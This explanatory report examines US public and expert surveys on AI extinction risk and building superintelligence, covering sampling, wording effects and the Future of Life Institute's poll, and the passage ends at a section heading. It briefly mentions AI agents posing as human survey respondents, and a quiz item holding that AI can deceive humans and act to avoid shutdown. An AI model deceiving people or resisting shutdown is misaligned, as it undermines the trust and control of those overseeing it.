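# Public and Expert Opinion on Building Superintelligence: What the Surveys Show and What Is Claimed from Them

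## What the surveys ask and how to read them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Meta, have said they intend to build it. Pollsters have asked the public about these plans, and academics have put similar questions to AI researchers. The answers now matter to policy because one proposed prohibition would be lifted only with expert and public support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no threshold for either condition.

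### Terms and questions

Human-level AI, which matches humans across most tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Survey writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), "expert-level AI" or "high-level machine intelligence", and some use "superhuman AI" to mean superintelligence. The definitions of these terms differ. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Institute released with its statement. The poll described expert-level AI as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

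Other surveys have used a weaker definition or none. In *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a survey of the American public, the AI policy research centre GovAI asked about machines that could beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. AI researchers had been given a stricter definition in 2016, so comparing the two groups' forecasts partly means comparing answers to different questions. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that runs a recurring survey on AI, gave its respondents no definitions. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports their median forecasts as two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Either many respondents expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost at once, or they do not distinguish between the two.

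People who write about the results often conflate four questions: whether AI is dangerous, whether it could end humanity, whether development should slow down, and whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to the next. Someone who fears for jobs may want a slowdown but think extinction absurd, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still want to go ahead because they hope for cures or think a rival would do it anyway. Extinction risk strictly means the chance that AI ends the human species, but many surveys combine it with permanent loss of human control in a single item. Being concerned about extinction is also different from thinking it likely, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance is reason enough for concern.

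Answers within one sample can differ widely depending on the question. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both, although pausing development is different from slowing it. Only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

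### Random samples and opt-in panels

For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so that everybody has a known chance of selection. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) explains that this allows 1,500 people to represent 340 million. Probability sampling is also slow and expensive. The cheaper alternative is an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments. The pollster picks respondents from the pool to fill quotas for characteristics such as age and sex, then weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample resembles the population.

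In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth", and media around the world repeated the figure. The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, then put the question, with the same wording and format, to a panel that it recruits by post from randomly chosen home addresses. It got 3%, as reported in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). Pew attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", who click through a survey for the reward and tend to say yes to whatever they are asked. In an earlier Pew opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

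This kind of error distorts rare views far more than common ones. If 5% of a sample say yes to everything, a view that 3% of the other respondents hold will show up at about 8%, while a view that 60% of them hold will show up at 62%. Courtney Kennedy, who runs survey methods at Pew, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling that opt-in polls can come close to random samples on the broad opinions of all adults, but that they have problems with young adults and with rare views or behaviours. So an opt-in poll finding that most people want AI regulated is more reliable than one finding that a small minority would welcome extinction.

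Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three random panels with 28 benchmarks, mostly official statistics on matters such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the random panels by 2.6. But all three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join survey panels are also more likely to vote.

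The political scientist John Sides thinks many readers drew too much from the Holocaust case. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (2024), he points out that opt-in polls did better than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov, the firm behind the 20% figure, is among the better opt-in pollsters. That is fair, but even YouGov has since had to disown a finding that young Britons were returning to church, after it discovered fraudulent respondents in the data (Langer 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*).

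AI has made the problem worse. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested respondents on seven platforms to detect AI agents posing as people. The share who failed ranged from 6% to 41% across platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Which panel a pollster buys from can therefore matter as much as whether the panel is opt-in.

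### The margin of error and what it leaves out

Nearly every poll comes with a margin of error. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and it is widest when $p$ is one half. That works out at about 3 points either way for 1,000 people, 2.2 for 2,000 and 6.9 for a subgroup of 200, which is why a poll's figures for, say, young Republicans deserve less trust than its headline. Weighting widens the margin further. Pew's AI survey of October 2026 had 5,273 respondents, for whom the formula gives 1.35 points; Gottfried, Anderson and Park (2026), in *Methodology*, report 1.5.

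The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, says in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls, but many opt-in pollsters still report one. Bryson Gillette reports 2.2 points, the textbook figure for 2,000 people with nothing added for weighting. The firm reached its respondents by text message and through a panel. It says on its methodology page that they were randomly selected, but doesn't explain how the panel found its members. If the panel's members signed themselves up, the 2.2-point margin has no statistical basis for that part of the sample.

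Even for a perfect random sample, the margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is selected. It doesn't cover errors that arise because the pollster's list misses some people, or because people decline to answer, misunderstand the question or misreport their views. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) puts the real error at about twice the stated one. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results and finds that 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, when chance alone would produce 5%. Some of those misses come from guessing who will vote, which a poll about AI doesn't have to do. But a poll about superintelligence has no election result to check it against, so its errors go undetected.

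Specialists disagree about whether a survey's total error can be quantified. AAPOR holds that it cannot, but Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" based on the largest error that sampling and all other sources could produce together. A very large sample does not fix the problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examines surveys including one run through Facebook, which had about 250,000 responses a week and still overestimated the number of vaccinated adults compared with the official count.

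The response rate is the share of the people invited who answered. Pew's October 2026 survey had a rate of 88% among the panel members it approached, but only 3% once Gottfried, Anderson and Park allow for everybody who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out. A rate of 3% sounds fatal and need not be. What does the damage is non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. If a share $r$ of the invited reply, the bias is

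$$(1-r)\times(\text{average among repliers}-\text{average among the silent})$$

and when the two averages are equal it is zero, however low the response. Suppose a third reply and 60% of them want a pause. If 50% of the silent want one too, the true figure is about 53%, and the poll is nearly 7 points too high. If nothing at all is known about the silent, the truth could lie anywhere from 20% to 87%. Weighting helps only so far as the traits that the pollster weights by, such as age and education, also track the opinion in question.

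Surveys of experts are more prone to this than polls of the public. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a questionnaire on its dangers, or those who find the worry silly may be, and weighting by age will not show which group is overrepresented. Surveyors also have no list of AI experts equivalent to the postal address list, because somebody first has to decide who counts as one. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* lists low response, poor international representation and one-off designs among the usual drawbacks of surveys of scientists in any field.

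### Wording

Question framing covers the wording, the answer options and whatever the respondent reads beforehand, and any of these can shift a result by more than the margin of error. The standard way to measure the effect is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster gives randomly chosen halves of the sample different versions of a question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". It also gives an example of the effect of question order. In December 2008, 78% said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% did when asked straight after a question about President Bush.

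Agree-or-disagree questions increase agreement, since people with no firm view tend to agree. Offering a middle option reduces the share of people who choose either side. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) discusses a 2026 Pew question on AI in daily life, in which 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

A list of options also suggests answers that people might not have thought of themselves. After the 2008 election, 58% of voters picked the economy from a list as the issue that had mattered most to them, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. The unprompted figure is the better guide to salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when nobody has brought it up. Almost every poll on superintelligence prompts its respondents. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson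 Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits. Few people would have had either idea in mind before the poll.

### Three figures from the same ten answers

Expert surveys usually ask for a probability, and whoever reports the results then has to combine the answers into a single number. For example, ten hypothetical experts might put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 90 percent.

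The median is the middle answer or, with an even number of people, the midpoint of the middle two, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which here is 180 divided by 10, or 18%. Four of the ten people, or 40%, gave an answer of at least 10%. One newspaper can therefore accurately report that the typical expert sees a 5% risk, another that experts on average see an 18% risk, and a campaigner can accurately say that four in ten experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

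The gap between the median and the mean comes from the two experts who answered 50% and 90%, whose answers make up 140 of the 180 points. If the most worried expert had said 50% instead of 90%, the mean would drop to 14% and the median would not change. The median better represents a typical expert's view, but the mean can be justified when the aim is a single probability that gives every expert's number equal weight. The share of experts above a cut-off depends heavily on the cut-off chosen. Six of these ten put the risk at 5% or more, and six put it below 10%, so a writer could cite a majority from the same list to support either alarm or calm.

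Non-response can affect the result more than the choice between these figures does. If the two most worried experts don't reply, the mean falls from 18% to 5% and the median falls to 3.5%. If instead the four least worried don't reply, the mean rises to 29%, the median rises to 12.5%, and two-thirds of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

### Plurality, majority and consensus

A plurality is the largest group when no group reaches half. A majority is more than half. Consensus is near-unanimity within a defined group on a stated proposition, and the threshold for it is a matter of convention. *1st Global Consensus for Clinical Guidelines*, a survey of dental specialists on implants for toothless upper jaws, notes that there is no universally accepted method and uses more than 75% agreement for consensus and more than 95% for strong consensus.

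Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 34% of US adults in the Institute's poll said superhuman AI should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. This was the most popular answer, and so a plurality. Another 30% said it should never be developed. Together the two groups make up 64%, a clear majority, which the Future of Life Institute calls "a strong consensus". By the dentists' thresholds, 64% is not a consensus of any kind. The two groups agree that superhuman AI should not be developed now, but they would disagree if someone proved it safe.

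## Polls of Americans on whether AI could threaten humanity

Since at least 2015, American pollsters have asked whether AI endangers humanity. In 2026 alone, the share of people who see a danger has ranged from about a quarter to more than three-quarters, mostly because the questions differ. Concern has risen over time, but by less than the headlines suggest. Only one firm has often repeated the same question about extinction, and it found about the same level of concern in April 2026 as in April 2023.

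### The first polls, 2015 to 2023

In 2015 Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were worried about AI as a threat to humanity's survival and 55% were not. When it asked again in a phone poll of 805 people in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, 55% were worried and 44% were not. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes both polls.

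Answers to Monmouth's other AI questions barely changed over those eight years. The share expecting more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share expecting AI to hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%. The added worry was therefore specifically about human survival rather than AI in general.

Two polls from the years in between are hard to reconcile. In 2017, Morning Consult asked 2,200 people online whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50% agreed. A year later, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked 1,535 people online whether AI is a threat to humans, and 32% said yes. Taken literally, a larger share thought AI was the greatest threat than thought it was a threat. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated the first figure, and 44% of the Brookings sample answered neither yes nor no.

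Polling increased in spring 2023. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 people online about AI causing human extinction, and 46% were concerned while 40% were not. A follow-up poll of 1,000 people the next week also found 46% concerned. In May, Reuters/Ipsos polled 4,415 people online and reported that 61% believed the uncontrollable effects of AI could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk. The wording presupposed that AI has uncontrollable effects and covered only how harmful they could be. That same month, Quinnipiac University polled 1,819 people by phone and found that 54% thought AI was a danger to humanity and 31% thought it would benefit humanity.

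Three pollsters also asked Americans whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording came from a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, had published that spring. According to AI Impacts, 55% agreed in a YouGov poll, 59% in one by the research group Rethink Priorities, and 70% of voters in one by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. Because the statement doesn't specify the size of the risk, people who think it is tiny can also agree.

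### The polls of 2025 and 2026

YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on 5–7 March 2025. It asked how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 37% were concerned (14% very and 23% somewhat), 49% were not very or not at all concerned, and 15% weren't sure.

In October 2025 a Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% of respondents thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a Bryson Gillette poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) released the same month, half of the 2,000 respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if developers did not put proper safeguards in place.

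The Argument, a US online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

Several polls followed in September 2026. Public First surveyed Americans online for Politico on 13–15 September and found that 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 78% saw some risk. The breakdown comes from *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a story by the Turkish agency Anadolu carried in the Express Tribune, also reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

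The Quinnipiac University Poll called randomly generated phone numbers and asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, it reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% together. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

### Why the figures differ so much

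Whether a person counts as worried about AI in these polls depends on the question. In the week of the Politico poll, according to Sputnik, two employees of the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%. A respondent who believed that figure would presumably be concerned, like Quinnipiac's 73%, and would probably call the risk moderate or large, like Politico's 63%. But they would not be among The Argument's 27%, because an event with a 10% chance is unlikely.

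Quinnipiac's question was especially easy to agree with, because "could" covers any probability above zero, "potentially" repeats it, and a threat to human survival is less severe than extinction. YouGov's phrase, "will cause the end of the human race", is much starker, but YouGov also asks only about concern over a possibility. The Argument instead asked people to make a forecast.

The answer options also affect the results. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute used YouGov to ask 1,001 voters about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, and 76% said they were concerned (24% extremely, 19% very and 33% somewhat). YouGov's own polls had found 46% three months earlier. The Institute's scale had three levels of concern and one for people who weren't concerned, whereas YouGov's standard scale has two of each. This difference probably explains a good part of the 30-point gap, but perhaps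 not all of it, because the polls also differed in who took part and what else they asked.

Answers vary no less when polls ask for a probability. In March 2023 Public First offered 2,052 people six options for the chance that advanced AI makes humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 people for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. Half of Public First's options were 1% or lower, which may have suggested to people without a number in mind that a small one was sensible. Answers also depend on the period the question covers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

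Stricter wording does not always produce a lower figure. Yahoo/YouGov and The Argument both asked whether a catastrophe was likely, but Yahoo/YouGov got 53% and The Argument got 27%. The Argument polled only registered voters, about seven months later, but these differences seem too small to explain a 26-point gap. Perhaps "destroy humanity" makes many people think of a ruined civilisation with survivors, and "go extinct" does not. Or perhaps few people have a settled view, so small differences in a questionnaire could change many answers.

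Another YouGov result also suggests that views are unsettled. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that technology of any kind would cause the end of the human race. In its poll that spring, 45% were concerned that AI would. The first figure should be higher, because it should include everyone concerned about AI as well as people concerned only about other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The gap is within the margin of error, but asking about all technologies still did not yield a higher figure than asking about AI alone.

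### How much concern has risen

Few of the polls on AI danger can be used to measure a trend, which requires the same pollster, the same question and roughly the same sampling method each time. The figures of 37% in March 2025, 53% in October, 63% in mid-September 2026 and 73% at the end of that month come from four different questions, so they don't establish that alarm doubled in eighteen months.

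YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closest. YouGov repeated it in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and again in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with matching wording, probably also by YouGov.

| Dates | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | AI Impacts |
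| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | YouGov |

Concern fell by about ten points after spring 2023 and then came back. Whether the recovery is more than chance depends on the margin for a difference between two polls, which is larger than the margin for either one. If the polls have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, it is

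$$\sqrt{m_1^2+m_2^2}$$

YouGov gives margins of error of 4 points for March 2025 and 3.8 for April 2026, so the margin for the difference is about 5.5 points. The 8-point rise between those two polls exceeds that, but the 2-point change between June 2025 and April 2026 could easily be noise. This calculation treats an opt-in panel as a random sample, which overstates its precision. But the panel's bias is probably similar in each poll, so opt-in polls can be better at measuring changes in opinion than the level of opinion at any one time.

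In the same YouGov polls, the share of respondents who said AI was already more intelligent than people, or was at least somewhat likely to become so, fell from 60% in March 2025 to 54% in April 2026. Concern about the end of the human race rose over the same period, so a growing belief in superintelligence does not seem to explain why Americans are more worried.

Quinnipiac's survival question has no earlier result for comparison, since the 54% from 2023 came from a question about danger versus benefit. But Quinnipiac has repeated a more general question, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and 53% in September.

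### The news before the September 2026 polls

The September polls came during a public argument about AI risk. The Express Tribune said the Politico result came "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", and Quinnipiac opened its release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

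Many respondents had therefore probably just heard people inside the industry say that AI could kill everyone. Their answers still have value, since people ought to take account of what insiders tell them. But the polls were taken when coverage was at a high point, so they can't show how much of the concern will last. Pollsters also tend to ask about a danger when it is in the news, so more polls were probably taken in anxious weeks than in calm ones.

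The limited before-and-after evidence suggests that such episodes do not change general attitudes much. Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question gave almost the same result in September as in March. In April and June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out between the two polls, and the share who worried a fair amount or more went from 29% to 32%. The September warnings may still have raised fear of extinction in particular, which neither question measures.

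Some coverage overstated the findings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, which asked how big the risk was, not how people felt about it. YouGov's April 2026 poll did ask about feelings and let respondents choose as many words as they liked from a list. In that poll, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared".

### Extinction beside other worries

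When Quinnipiac then asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This is consistent with the 73% on the survival question, which did not specify who or what would be behind the threat. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to build a weapon could answer "very concerned" without believing that AI will ever act against human wishes. Campaigners who cite the 73% as evidence that people fear losing control of AI are therefore overinterpreting it.

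In YouGov's polls, far fewer Americans are very concerned about extinction than about more familiar effects of AI. In the April 2026 survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. The survey also asked about fifteen other possible effects, showing each respondent a random ten. The share who were very concerned was 63% for misleading deepfakes, 57% for a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54% for the erosion of privacy and 45% for the replacement of jobs. The lowest share for any of the fifteen was 37%, for the reinforcement of societal biases.

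Americans also rank AI below several other possible causes of extinction. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three causes they thought most likely. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, an asteroid 22%, and robots or AI 16%, one point ahead of a volcano or tsunami. In Morning Consult's 2017 poll, half of the respondents had agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. The two polls are eight years apart, but the more important difference is probably that YouGov showed its respondents alternatives. Public First got a similar result in March 2023, when 28% considered AI a real risk to human civilisation, the lowest share for any of the seven dangers listed.

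Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seldom treat it as a political priority. Jain found that only 6% of voters surveyed by The Argument named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it there.

### The general mood

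Surveys that draw random samples consistently find that Americans view AI more negatively than positively. Roser compared five of them from 2026, leaving out opt-in polls, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the questions and the size of the gap differed. In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October 2026, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February and March and found that 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, while 17% expected a positive effect.

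These surveys show roughly the same trend as YouGov's extinction question, with a jump or a peak around 2023. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, the same as in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern about AI is high in 2026, but on all three measures it was about as high in 2023.

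Concern about AI may have kept rising since the summer. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports from Pew's October survey that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast, and that more expect it to harm the environment and schools over the next twenty years. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that month that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A larger share, 74%, had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in Quinnipiac's September poll. In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

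Opinion has shifted fastest among young adults. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* describes the same trend and links it partly to jobs. Regular use doesn't seem to reassure people much. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, from August 2026, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all respondents.

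The parties have moved apart. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, but by August 2026 Republicans were the more confident party. The gap in general concern is still modest. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap is wider on how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious.

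Almost all of the change in concern about AI ending humanity has been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. The later figures date from the month of the industry warnings, so part of the increase among liberals may be temporary.

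## Polls on whether superintelligence should be built, paused or banned

People who think AI is dangerous may still want companies to build it, so polls about the danger can't show what Americans want done. Pollsters have asked directly what should be done since at least 2018, but most of their questions concern AI in general and how fast companies should develop it, and few mention superintelligence. Support for some kind of stop has ranged from 30% to nearly 70%, and much of that variation comes from whether the pollster also offered a milder option.

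### Questions from 2018 to 2023

In 2018 GovAI asked 2,000 Americans how much they supported or opposed developing high-level machine intelligence, its term for human-level AI. Of these, 31% supported it, including only 8% who supported it strongly, and 27% opposed it. Another 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know, so people who took no side were the largest group. Men, people on high incomes and people with programming experience were more supportive than others, but no demographic group had a majority in favour.

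GovAI's respondents supported high-level machine intelligence slightly less than AI in general, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their support had a correlation of 0.69 with the long-run effect they expected it to have on humanity, so differences in expectations account statistically for nearly half of the differences in support (0.69 squared is about 0.48). News that changes what people expect from advanced AI might therefore also change whether they want it built, although a correlation can't show which comes first.

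In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and about seven in ten supported government regulation to slow AI development. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute the same year, 63% said that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence.

The two results are evidence that most people preferred a ban to no ban. They do not show that 63% of Americans want nobody ever to build superintelligence, because both surveys asked about only one proposal. A respondent who would accept superintelligence once somebody had shown it to be safe could not say so, and probably backed the ban because rejecting it would have sounded like consent to carry on as before.

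Questions about the speed of AI development gave very different results in the same period. AI Impacts lists a Public First poll in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, while 50% wanted it to continue at about the same pace (39%) or accelerate (11%). But when Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, gave people an argument for slowing down and an argument against, 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second. Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% chose "unchecked development of AI", while 21% chose government regulation slowing AI down. The word "unchecked" makes development sound reckless, and Public First's option of continuing at about the same pace was an easy choice for anyone without a firm view.

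### What respondents read in the Future of Life Institute poll

Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel. The poll offered a wider range of answers than the ban questions of 2023 and gave respondents much more to read. The report begins with people's use of AI and their knowledge of what it can already do. If the questionnaire ran in the same order, respondents had already been thinking about these topics when they reached the main question.

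Respondents read a description of expert-level AI with seven examples, such as running a research project from start to finish without human guidance, or diagnosing illness as well as a specialist. The description named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies working on such systems. Respondents then rated seven benefits as reasons to develop expert-level AI and six risks as reasons not to.

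A similar description of superhuman AI followed, with examples including strategic planning that could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and AI systems that design even better AI systems. This time respondents rated six benefits, including an end to disease, ageing and death, and six risks, including the extinction of humanity. The question of whether anyone should develop these systems appears later in the report. By that point a respondent would have considered 25 arguments, 13 for development and 12 against.

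By that count the poll was fair, and both descriptions mentioned the benefits that proponents expect and the risks that critics warn of. But respondents read that many AI researchers expect a rapid move from expert-level to superhuman AI, not that other researchers doubt it. The results are best understood as the views of people who have just read a short briefing. Bryson Gillette reports no results for a comparison group that skipped the descriptions, so the briefing could have shifted opinion in either direction.

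### The answers on superhuman AI

Respondents chose a position on each of the two technologies. The figures below combine Bryson Gillette's results with the Future of Life Institute's more detailed split for expert-level AI.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
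| In between ("ambiguous") | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The remaining 4% in each column presumably weren't sure. Bryson Gillette counts people in the top two rows as "not bought in", which gives the 64% figure for superhuman AI. People in the "ambiguous" group tended to want government regulators to determine how companies develop advanced AI, so the group probably includes many who would accept development under supervision.

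The share who say "never" is 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. Six of those points come from the conditional group, six from the ambiguous group and only one from people content with normal or rapid development. Enthusiasts therefore hardly distinguish between the two technologies, while cautious people are more opposed to the superhuman one. The enthusiasts were also an unusual group, younger and more Republican than other respondents. Two-thirds were men and 22% worked in technology. The 64% resembled the whole sample in ideology.

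In its own account of the poll, the Future of Life Institute says that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but that counts only those who wanted the technology developed as quickly as possible. About another 11% were content for superhuman AI to go through normal business processes. They hardly oppose the status quo, so 16% is the better figure. Bryson Gillette's summary puts support for normal or rapid development of expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but the figure in the detailed results is 17%.

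The 34% who would wait until safety is confirmed may disagree about what counts as confirmation. Some might want a theoretical proof, since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, and that proof may never come. Others might have in mind tests like those a new aircraft goes through before it carries passengers, which would allow companies to build the system first. The question also didn't specify who would confirm that the system was safe. The group may therefore include some people who are close to wanting a ban and others who would be satisfied by a good set of tests.

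### Benefits, risks and a confusing scale

A majority called each of the six possible benefits of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it, ranging from 67% for solving all major scientific challenges to 53% for expanding human capabilities and consciousness. A majority also called each of the six risks a good reason not to develop it, ranging from 66% for both extinction and AI becoming impossible to control to 61% for the transformation of human society and values. The 67% who saw scientific progress as a good reason to build superhuman AI and the 64% who opposed building it for now add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must have held both views.

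Support for expert-level AI's benefits was higher still, at 83% for curing diseases and 75% for better access to education and healthcare. Respondents rated the risks of both technologies about the same but saw less benefit in superhuman AI, which may explain why more of them would rule it out.

About 23% of respondents called human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may think extinction is too unlikely to count. Others could easily have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and ticked "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. If many people made that mistake, the poll understates how much the risks mattered to them. The results by knowledge of AI are consistent with this. Among people who did worst on the poll's quiz about AI, 48% called extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 79%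 of those who did best. But the two groups may simply disagree.

Bryson Gillette scored respondents on a 16-question quiz about current AI and found that 72% of high scorers and 49% of low scorers were "not bought in" to superhuman AI. This gap may not show that people become warier as they learn more, because the quiz partly measured the attitude it was supposed to explain. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and take actions to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has a reason to be wary.

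By contrast, people who said they knew a lot about AI were more supportive of developing it. Those claiming advanced or expert knowledge made up 36% of the group content with normal or rapid development of superhuman AI. Support for unrestricted development of advanced AI was 46% among them, 52% among people who work in AI, and 39% among both daily users and people with low quiz scores. Whether knowledge makes people cautious thus depends on whether pollsters test it or ask respondents to rate their own. People who work in AI also have a financial interest in its development.

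### Policies that respondents rated one at a time

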